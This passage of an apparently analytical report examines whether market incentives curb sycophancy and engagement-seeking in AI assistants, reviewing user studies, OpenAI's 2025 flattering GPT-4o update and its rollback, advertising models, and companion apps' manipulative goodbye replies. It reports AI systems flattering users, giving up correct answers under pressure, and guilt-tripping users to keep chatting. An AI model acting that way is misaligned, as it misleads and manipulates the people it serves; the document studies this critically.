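In the first three rows, the less sycophantic option is well below the current market's level of sycophancy, and people preferred the more sycophantic option. In the last two rows, the less sycophantic option is at about the market level, and people showed no preference for the more sycophantic one.

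An invented example shows how the same person could fit every row. Suppose an assistant's sycophancy, s, runs from 0 to 10, and its appeal to her is 10 − (s − 5)². An ordinary assistant at 5 has an appeal of 10, one with the validation stripped out, at 2, has an appeal of 1, and an especially flattering one, at 7, has an appeal of 6. She takes the flattering one if offered only the last two, but the ordinary one if offered all three.

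The hypothesis is also plausible because companies reward their models for the replies that people prefer in brief comparisons. This training should bring models near the level of sycophancy that people like in such comparisons. That would also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy since 2024 across a set of models that included those behind the leading assistants of September 2026.

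But making an assistant less sycophantic probably affects satisfaction more than making it more sycophantic. On a benchmark of agreement with users' stated opinions, the objective version built by Naveed and Fain agreed 55% of the time, the baseline 72% and the strongly sycophantic version 90%. The drop of 17 percentage points from the baseline lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points, while the rise of 18 made no detectable difference. The small losses that Conlon and Schwardmann found also suggest that the effect is small on the flattering side.

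A company that doesn't know exactly how much flattery users like most loses little by flattering too much but a lot by flattering too little, so it has a reason to err towards flattery. The market may therefore discourage extreme sycophancy without pushing companies to reduce it below its current level. The amount of flattery users like most also isn't necessarily the amount that serves them best. In Naveed and Fain's study, the baseline version gave up correct answers under pressure much more often than the objective version did.

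The main rival explanation is that the studies used different tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to invest money, forecast earnings and divide small sums with strangers. In tasks like these a person mostly wants to get the answer right, and an assistant that only agrees with her is little help. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about personal troubles, where people also want to feel understood. People may prefer a level of sycophancy near the market level for investments and well above it for quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less keen to consult the chatbot about moral decisions than about others, so even within that experiment, what people wanted from it depended on the task.

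Adding an ordinary assistant to the three that Ibrahim and colleagues offered would test this. If most people still picked the sycophantic one when discussing a personal problem, the level of sycophancy people like most for such problems would be higher than in the assistants companies now sell, and competition could push companies towards that level.

The experiments also don't show how much of the lost approval was due to coldness rather than frankness. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed. A friend can say "I think you're being unfair to her" in a way that makes the listener feel cared for. If an assistant could do the same, it might lose much less approval than the objective version did. The woman about to end a ten-year friendship might dislike a list of flaws in her reasoning but accept a gentle question about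 whether her friend knows she is hurt.

### How much tastes differ

An average can hide the fact that people want opposite things. The best evidence on this comes from LMArena, a public website where people type a request, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses 85,257 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how features of a reply affect the vote, and how much those effects vary from person to person.

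One of the features is positive tone, which includes remarks such as "insightful question". It is only one part of sycophancy, since a cheerful reply can still tell the user that she is wrong. Caoui estimates that the average user's taste for positive tone is 0.05, on a scale where zero means indifference. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is 0.43. Caoui assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, so these figures imply that about 55% of people like a positive tone and 45% dislike it.

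Suppose two replies to a typical request differ only in tone, one positive and the other neutral. When voting for one or the other, an average user would choose the positive reply about 51% of the time. A user whose taste for positive tone is one standard deviation above average would choose it 62% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below average would choose it 41% of the time.

People agree much more about intelligence. A 10-point rise on a 100-point index of benchmark scores is worth 0.34 to the average user, with a standard deviation of only 0.08, so almost everyone wants it. Preferences for capability vary more by task than by person, while the reverse is true for tone and formatting.

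This is encouraging for choice, because a market with varied tastes can support varied products. Tastes also varied in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where 45% of people chose the neutral or the challenging assistant, even though both differed from ordinary products more than most companies would allow. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users would be a large market for a frank assistant.

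Tone has only a small effect on which assistant people choose. By Caoui's estimates, a positive tone is worth as much to the average user as 1.6 points on the intelligence index. Even for a user whose liking for positive tone is one standard deviation above average, a lead of about 14 points would outweigh it. A person who dislikes cheerfulness will therefore often put up with it to get a more intelligent assistant. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's view that companies have some freedom in how their assistants treat people, and weakens the hope that users will punish bad treatment by leaving.

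LMArena's users are more technical than most, and they vote mainly on single replies, without paying anything or giving up an assistant they already use. Their votes are good evidence that people's tastes differ, but we can't infer much from them about what anyone would choose after a month of use.

### When people like an assistant less and want it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking, which is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, which is the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may get little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still feel a strong urge to light it. If the same can happen with AI assistants, people's continued use of a product is weaker evidence that they enjoy it, let alone that it is good for them.

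Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a pattern added directly to the model's internal activity while it wrote its replies. Unlike a written instruction, a steering vector is hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently. At a strength (λ) of 0, the model behaved as usual. At +1 it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed great personal interest in the user, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

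They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths. They also assigned half the people to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to discuss British politics.

| | Effect of relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
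| How helpful people found it | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher, and the gap grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

The engagement gap shrank as people's ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and their ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. If both trends stayed linear, the gap would disappear after about 11 more sessions. Trends rarely stay linear, but on this evidence a company that judged its assistant by people's first conversations would overestimate how much they'd enjoy its friendliness a month later. A user who relied on a short trial would make the same mistake, much like the one who tried assistants A and B for a month each.

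Meanwhile people became more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, and faster in the relationship-seeking ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a parallel study who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random. On average, relationship-seeking versions got no more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest version. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence that people grow attached to AI in general than that friendliness has a special effect.

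Kirk and colleagues note that attachment grows and excitement fades in many happy marriages too, but that in a good relationship people usually also feel better understood over time and benefit in other ways. In their trial, people felt less understood by the model as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Conversations with those versions improved people's mood a little more, but this advantage also faded. Four weeks of these conversations made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

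The averages conceal very different reactions. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by how their liking and wanting changed over the month.

| | Liked it more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more over time | 45% | 23% |
| Wanted it less, or no more, over time | 14% | 18% |

The 23% who came to want the model more while liking it less resemble people with a dependency, though the evidence is trends in their ratings over a month, not diagnoses. Relationship-seeking versions of the model added about one such person for every 23 users, and combining those versions with emotional conversations added about one for every 11. The largest group came to both like and want the model more, as a defender of the market would hope.

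### The appeal of friendliness also peaks

People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, when the strength of its relationship-seeking (λ) was 0.5, and they liked it less at full strength. Sycophancy follows the same general pattern, with people liking a middle level best. With only five strengths tested, the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 to see how relationship-seeking ordinary products were. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their test model at a λ of 0.28, and scores were rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies therefore had room to make their assistants both friendlier and more popular, and were moving in that direction.

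This differs from the evidence on sycophancy, where models already seem to be near the level people prefer. If both findings are right, competition gives companies little reason to make assistants more flattering, but it does give them a reason to make assistants more like friends, up to a point. Kirk and colleagues found the most attachment at that same point, so competition would push assistants toward about the level that people find hardest to give up, though well short of the most extreme companion.

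### Whether flattery wears off too

Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness, not agreement, and people might tire of one but not the other. Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement by randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which unthinking support might do harm, such as neglecting sleep, refusing to help someone or, like the woman with the unsent message, ending a friendship.

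Flattery kept its appeal better than friendliness had. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their conversations as more helpful throughout, and felt better after them. Their sense that the assistant understood them grew over the three weeks, and faster than in the neutral group, although the assistant kept no memory between conversations. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite. People may tire of a machine that claims to have feelings sooner than they tire of hearing that they are right. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

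By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The typical person in the sycophantic group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before.

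Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people's ratings of how well they felt understood were 0.56 points higher for other people than for the assistant. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing could statistically account for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. A shorter experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

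The fall in satisfaction was small, on a secondary measure, and relative to people who used a neutral assistant, not people who used none. The sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on general mood or willingness to admit being wrong. Larger effects may take more than three weeks to appear, or the effects may not grow.

In an older trial, from 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The trial is often cited as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely, but lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The researchers assigned people a type of chatbot and a type of conversation, not an amount of use. The later trials avoid this problem by assigning the assistant's behavior at random, and they found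 much smaller effects on wellbeing, or none.

The evidence that assistants harm the average user is therefore weak, and the evidence that they help is no stronger. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had talked to the model only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect. For most people, the likely drawback of a companionable assistant is that it takes time they could have spent on something better.

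### Why people stay when they enjoy it less

The trials suggest two reasons why people may keep using a friendly assistant even after the novelty wears off and they enjoy it less. Leaving becomes more painful as they grow attached, and the alternatives may become less attractive if friends seem less understanding than they used to. The assistant's maker may therefore not have to offer something better to keep them.

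An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. In the first week, an evening with the assistant is worth 8 to a user and an evening with friends is worth 6, so she gains 2 by staying with the assistant. By the fourth week, an evening with the assistant is worth only 7. But an evening with friends now feels worth 5.5, and missing the assistant would lower that to 4.5. She now gains 2.5 by staying, so she is less likely to leave even though she enjoys the assistant less.

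Enjoyment fell and attachment grew in the trial of friendliness, and satisfaction with other people fell in the trial of flattery, but no experiment has found all three changes in the same people. If they do occur together, they would weaken Sotala's argument that users move to more wholesome products, and make retention (the share of customers who keep using a product) a poor guide to how well a company treats people. Bursztyn and colleagues found that social media can gain users by making life worse for people who aren't on it. An assistant might do something similar to a single user by making her life without it seem worse than before.

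Staying with an assistant isn't always a mistake. A widower who enjoys his companion app a little less each month may still be better off with it than without it, but how much he would miss it isn't enough to tell whether he is.

### From experiments to purchases

Participants in these experiments chose by voting between two replies, giving a rating, saying which assistant they would continue with, or choosing a small chance of getting the same chatbot for a later task. Most of these choices came within minutes of the conversation, which favours whatever is pleasant straight away. Nobody bought an assistant or made a choice that resembled a calm decision to take out an annual subscription.

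The longer trials could show how people's feelings changed, but not whether they would have stopped using the assistant, because researchers paid them to keep coming back. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of those with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and dropout rates didn't differ detectably between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. People kept talking to an assistant that argued with them, which is mildly encouraging. But the payment gave them a reason to put up with the arguing, while a subscriber who is tired of it can open another app.

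Random assignment also prevents people from choosing their assistant, so a person who hates small talk may get a chatty one that she could avoid in a market. The trials therefore understate how well a varied market would serve people if they are good at finding the assistant that suits them, but understate the harm if lonely people are drawn to the assistants most likely to make them dependent. Conlon and Schwardmann found some support for the more hopeful view, since their participants chose AI advice more often for the kinds of task in which they later found it useful. However, those choices were about tasks, not about how an assistant would treat them.

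The assistants in both long trials were also much less capable than today's. They were models from 2024, and people talked to them at scheduled times. Many assistants now remember months of conversations. Memory had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but the model there had at most four weeks of conversations to remember. More capable assistants might be better at being frank without being cold, but they might equally be better at making people feel understood while telling them what they want to hear.

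Companies could answer most of these questions themselves. OpenAI or Google could give a slightly franker assistant to a random 1% of its users, then check after six months how many still used it and how many were glad to have it. The company would learn whether frankness drives customers away. Outsiders would learn this only if the company published the results.

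## What companies have done when appeal and welfare conflicted

OpenAI ran a similar test in April 2025, except that the new version turned out to be more flattering than the old one. The company was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers narrowed many candidates down to a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

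### The update that testers liked

Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy that could have backed them up, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. Managers released HH on April 25. A week later, OpenAI explained that they had faced a choice between good test results and the "subjective flags" of some expert testers, and had gone with the test results.

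According to the same explanation, OpenAI trains its models on a mix of signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when engineers tested it separately.

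When OpenAI released the HH version of ChatGPT to everyone, the most vocal users hated it. One got it to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

The withdrawal removed only the flattery that was blatant enough to annoy people. The restored version dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and it stayed in use for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went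 to hospital and three died. Case reports can't establish how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

OpenAI's test result fits poorly with the idea that people like about as much sycophancy as companies already offer. In the experiments, extra sycophancy either didn't change an assistant's appeal or slightly reduced it, whereas people came back to HH more often. HH also differed from its predecessor in other ways, such as its memory, which could explain the gain. But *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes someone who worked on GPT-4o as saying that training on user feedback had produced a "wow" bump in daily use. In notes on the article with the same title, the blogger ziyunli adds that early versions with heavy training of this kind barely improved at science or reasoning. Greater intelligence therefore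 probably doesn't explain the bump.

Both kinds of evidence may be right. Participants in most of the experiments judged an assistant within minutes, while OpenAI could count who came back the next day. Kirk and colleagues found that some people come to want an assistant more while liking it less, and a satisfaction survey would miss them. Tastes also vary, so an update can make users return slightly more often on average even if a vocal minority strongly dislikes it.

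### The model that people wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had made less validating and more likely to push back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

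When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two groups of angry users. Some had lost a tool that their work depended on. Others felt bereaved, including one who wrote, in a post that about 10,000 people upvoted, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the decision to lost customers but gives no numbers.

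A defender of markets can fairly count this as a success, because users complained and threatened to leave until the company brought back a product it had withdrawn. Many of them had ordinary reasons for wanting it, such as preferring GPT-4o for creative writing. Some may have missed only its warmth, which is different from sycophancy.

But the episode weakens the hope, drawn from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that subscriptions let people's long-term plans prevail over their impulses. Paying customers asked for the more sycophantic of two models, and they did so in writing over several days, so even if they were making a mistake, it wasn't an impulsive one. Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships with a model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. These users still got OpenAI to reverse a major product decision, perhaps because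 the most attached customers complain the hardest. Free users had lost the same model and did not get it back.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026, with 15 days' notice. People protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had a better personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

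It is unclear how many people that figure represents. Fortune (2026) took it to mean about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be about 900,000, since it had more than 900 million weekly users that month. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because it counts free users, who could not. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

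OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers can still build on GPT-4o, so a companion app can keep selling the personality that ChatGPT no longer offers.

### Daily use as a target

Three days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

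Whether people return to an app is a better measure than how long they spend in it, because opening an app is more deliberate than lingering in it. But people also return to things they are attached to, and HH had done well on this measure four months earlier. A company that rewards its staff when users return daily can therefore keep its promise about time spent, and its assistant can still gradually become more flattering.

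OpenAI set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% before the end of 2025. In October of that year Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that they faced the greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo containing the 5% goal. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner and colleagues report that he wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, adds that he wanted OpenAI to top LMArena, a website where strangers vote for the better of two replies.

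Altman thought by then that OpenAI could get the benefits of this training without its worst effects. He may have been right, since a company that tests for sycophancy can use feedback more safely than one that doesn't. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says OpenAI still missed another target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and had trouble keeping subscribers.

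Turley's message is the most direct evidence that a safer assistant lost some of its appeal, but it contains no published measurement. Google was improving Gemini at the same time, so GPT-5's manner may have mattered less than he thought. ChatGPT also kept growing with the safer models, from 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to more than 1.2 billion by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI had made the models friendlier in the meantime, which suggests that users disliked GPT-5 partly because it was cold.

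The people at greatest risk make up a tiny share of users. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI could lose all of them without much effect on its daily figures. It therefore has little commercial reason to protect or exploit them, and how it treats them depends mostly on what pleases its other users.

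### What advertising and subscriptions reward

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free and $8 plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, that some paid plans would stay ad-free, and that the company would not optimise for time spent. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the last promise would be the hardest to keep.

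ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its income at an annual rate of $1 billion in August. The rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It may fall back.

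The incentives that advertising creates depend on where the ads appear. OpenAI planned to put them below answers when a product was relevant to the conversation, and to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. A conversation about tents can therefore earn ad revenue that a conversation about depression can't. This gives OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT a good place to shop, and much less reason to prolong sad conversations. It still has some reason to prolong them, because a person who confides in ChatGPT every evening will probably also ask it what to buy.

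OpenAI also uses separate systems to pick advertisements and write answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular reply, but does not affect whether managers choose the next model for its effect on daily use.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that advertisements had made no difference to its measures of consumer trust. Trust is a poor guide to how well an assistant treats people, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic assistant more. Still, there is no good public evidence that advertising has made ChatGPT treat people worse. A company can also treat users worse without advertising, as OpenAI did when it released HH more than nine months before showing its first advertisement. In 2025 it needed growth to satisfy investors,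 which also gave it a reason to encourage daily use.

Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, it gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even clearly separate advertisements would encourage it to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It expects these incentives to grow once a company's revenue targets depend on advertising. It says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy.

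The policy removes one temptation, but it doesn't make Claude frank, as Anthropic's own figures on relationship advice show. Anthropic also gives up less revenue than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer users who would see advertisements.

| Source of income | What brings in more money | Likely effect on how the assistant treats users |
|---|---|---|
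| Advertising | Frequent use, especially for shopping | Encourages habit; may tempt the company to steer advice |
| Flat subscription | Renewals, with low use in between | Encourages whatever makes cancelling unpleasant or foolish |
| Business contracts | Results that an employer can check | Encourages accuracy, with little effect on private conversations |
| Paid extras in a companion app | Spending in emotional moments | Encourages attachment |

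Heavy users of a flat-rate subscription cost the seller money. Altman wrote on X in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Later that year, Anthropic introduced weekly limits that affected its heaviest subscribers, some of whom ran coding agents around the clock.

Neither case shows a company making its assistant less engaging to save money. A usage limit is a simpler way to control costs, and private conversations are cheap to provide compared with coding. Suppose an hour of chat costs a company five cents. A subscriber who talks for an hour every night costs it $1.50 a month, but if she cancels, it loses her $20 fee. The company would rather have her talk too much than cancel. So the flat-fee company in the earlier example, which gained by offering a calmer assistant, may be rare among companies that sell conversation.

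### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps face the conflict most directly because they sell companionship. OpenAI saw this in 2020, when the developer of Replika was using its technology and many Replika users were falling in love with their chatbots. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff argued over whether to let adults do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

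The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes on six popular apps. Five used manipulative replies, in about 37% of cases on average. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at a secret or photograph the user would miss. Others acted hurt, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user's arm to stop them from leaving. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

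The researchers then ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults said goodbye to a chatbot and received either a plain or a manipulative reply. The most effective manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a plain goodbye. People who get a plain goodbye have little reason to write more, so even a large multiple can amount to a few extra messages. Those who got manipulative replies stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some wrote back only to object.

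A user who says goodbye has indicated that she intends to stop, so the study avoids the usual difficulty of telling welcome use from unwelcome use. A company that counted only messages would record all the extra use after the goodbye as success.

In the last experiment, people who received manipulative replies felt more manipulated, were more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it, and thought the company more exposed to lawsuits. Needy and coercive replies provoked the strongest reactions. This supports Sotala's prediction that people will leave manipulative chatbots, but people who intend to leave may not do so, especially if they have talked to the same companion for a year. A company that learned from these results might also drop the coercive replies and keep the hints about photographs, which hold people's attention with less resentment.

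Character.AI made the most drastic change of any large companion app. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then ended them by November 25. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making stories.

A year later the company filed for bankruptcy protection to sell itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its staff blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the service would close if no suitable buyer came forward. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the company was losing $8 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs.

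The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that protecting children bankrupted the company. Its monthly advertising sales rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million over 13 months, a period that probably includes the restriction. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also describes lawsuits by several families, which added to the company's costs. The company has published no figure that separates the effect of losing teenagers from everything else. Its accounts do cast doubt on the assumption that engagement is always profitable, because a company whose users talk for hours and pay little can fail even with millions of devoted users.

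The sale creates a further risk for those users, because even those who chose the app because they trusted its makers have no say in who buys it. Their conversations are among the assets a buyer might want, and 2.1 million American accounts belong to people who said they were under 18. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the attorneys general want any buyer to honour users' choices to opt out.

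### Where the improvements came from

OpenAI withdrew HH after three days, mostly because of pressure from customers. Nobody had yet brought a wrongful-death suit against the company. Customers also won more control over ChatGPT's tone and a public promise of notice before OpenAI retired a model they liked. Users can see all of these things for themselves. In August, the same customers pushed in the opposite direction when they demanded GPT-4o back.

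Lawsuits and regulators did more for children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he died, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls in September. By February 2026 it was preparing a way for adults to name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). About a year after Megan Garcia sued it, Character.AI restricted minors, citing news reports and regulators' questions. Teenagers were not asking for these changes, though the order of events doesn't prove that outside pressure caused them.

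The cause of GPT-5's greater willingness to disagree is harder to identify. OpenAI's head of safety systems was already presenting his team's work on vulnerable users in June 2025, and the model came out before the Raines sued. Worrying emails from users, the company's joint study with MIT and press reports had all contributed. Some customers disliked the change and Turley thought it was hurting the product, so it is the best evidence that OpenAI accepted a commercial cost for its users' sake.

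Companies also seem to have made some smaller decisions out of conviction. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think it through. The woman with the unsent message would get questions instead of a verdict. Such advice wins few customers even when it is better, because users can rarely tell that they received better advice. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy also looks like a decision made out of conviction, since the company built the test before it sold Claude to the public.

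A company is as free to drop a policy of this kind as it was to adopt it. In October 2025, four years after it barred developers from using its models for adult content, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users.

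## Menus, defaults and the cost of switching

OpenAI's customers got GPT-4o back for a few months by complaining loudly. Most people who dislike how an assistant treats them are more likely to change a setting or open another company's app than to complain. Either takes a minute or two, so if few people do either, effort is probably not the obstacle.

### Settings for manner and settings for behavior

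ChatGPT has an unusually long menu of style settings. OpenAI introduced preset personalities alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, and by November the list included Friendly, Professional, Candid, Quirky and Cynical. In December OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Claude has offered writing styles, such as concise and explanatory, since 2024. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also let users save instructions in their own words.

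Other settings change what the assistant does. ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning style, all released in 2025, respond to homework with questions and hints before giving an answer. That year ChatGPT also began interrupting long sessions to ask whether it was a good time for a break. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT.

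| Setting | What it changes | How the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Personality or style | Wording, tone and humour | In the menu, at any time |
| Warmth and enthusiasm | Tone, and possibly accuracy | In the menu, at any time |
| Study or learning mode | Questions and hints come before answers | One click, in the middle of a task |
| Break reminder | Interrupts a long session | One click to carry on |
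| Saved instruction | Whatever the model will follow | By deleting it, or by arguing in the chat |
| Parents' quiet hours | When a teenager can use ChatGPT | By unlinking the account, which alerts the parent |

Changing an assistant's tone can also change its behavior. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained several models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A warmth setting in a menu probably works through instructions rather than retraining, so its effect may be smaller, but it may still make the assistant more agreeable than the user intended.

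Turning the warmth down doesn't guarantee more honesty. A woman who picked Candid because she wanted her reasoning tested could be told, "Send it, she's been a terrible friend and you know it." The reply is sycophantic, but its blunt tone could make her think the setting was working.

Written instructions can go further. Naveed and Fain made their "objective" assistant much firmer under pressure with instructions alone, and any user could save similar ones. But she would first have to suspect that her assistant gives in too easily, and this is hard to notice when she is the person it gives in to.

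### How many people use the settings

Companies publish little about who changes these settings, so the best evidence comes from similar choices, such as which model to use. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's users had to select a reasoning model, a slower kind that works through a problem before answering. Altman wrote on X in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers had used one on a given day. Once GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically, the shares rose to 7% and 24% within days. Many people evidently had a use for reasoning models but had never selected one, even when they were paying for access.

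Privacy settings are another related choice. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adult users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population of AI users. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trains models on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

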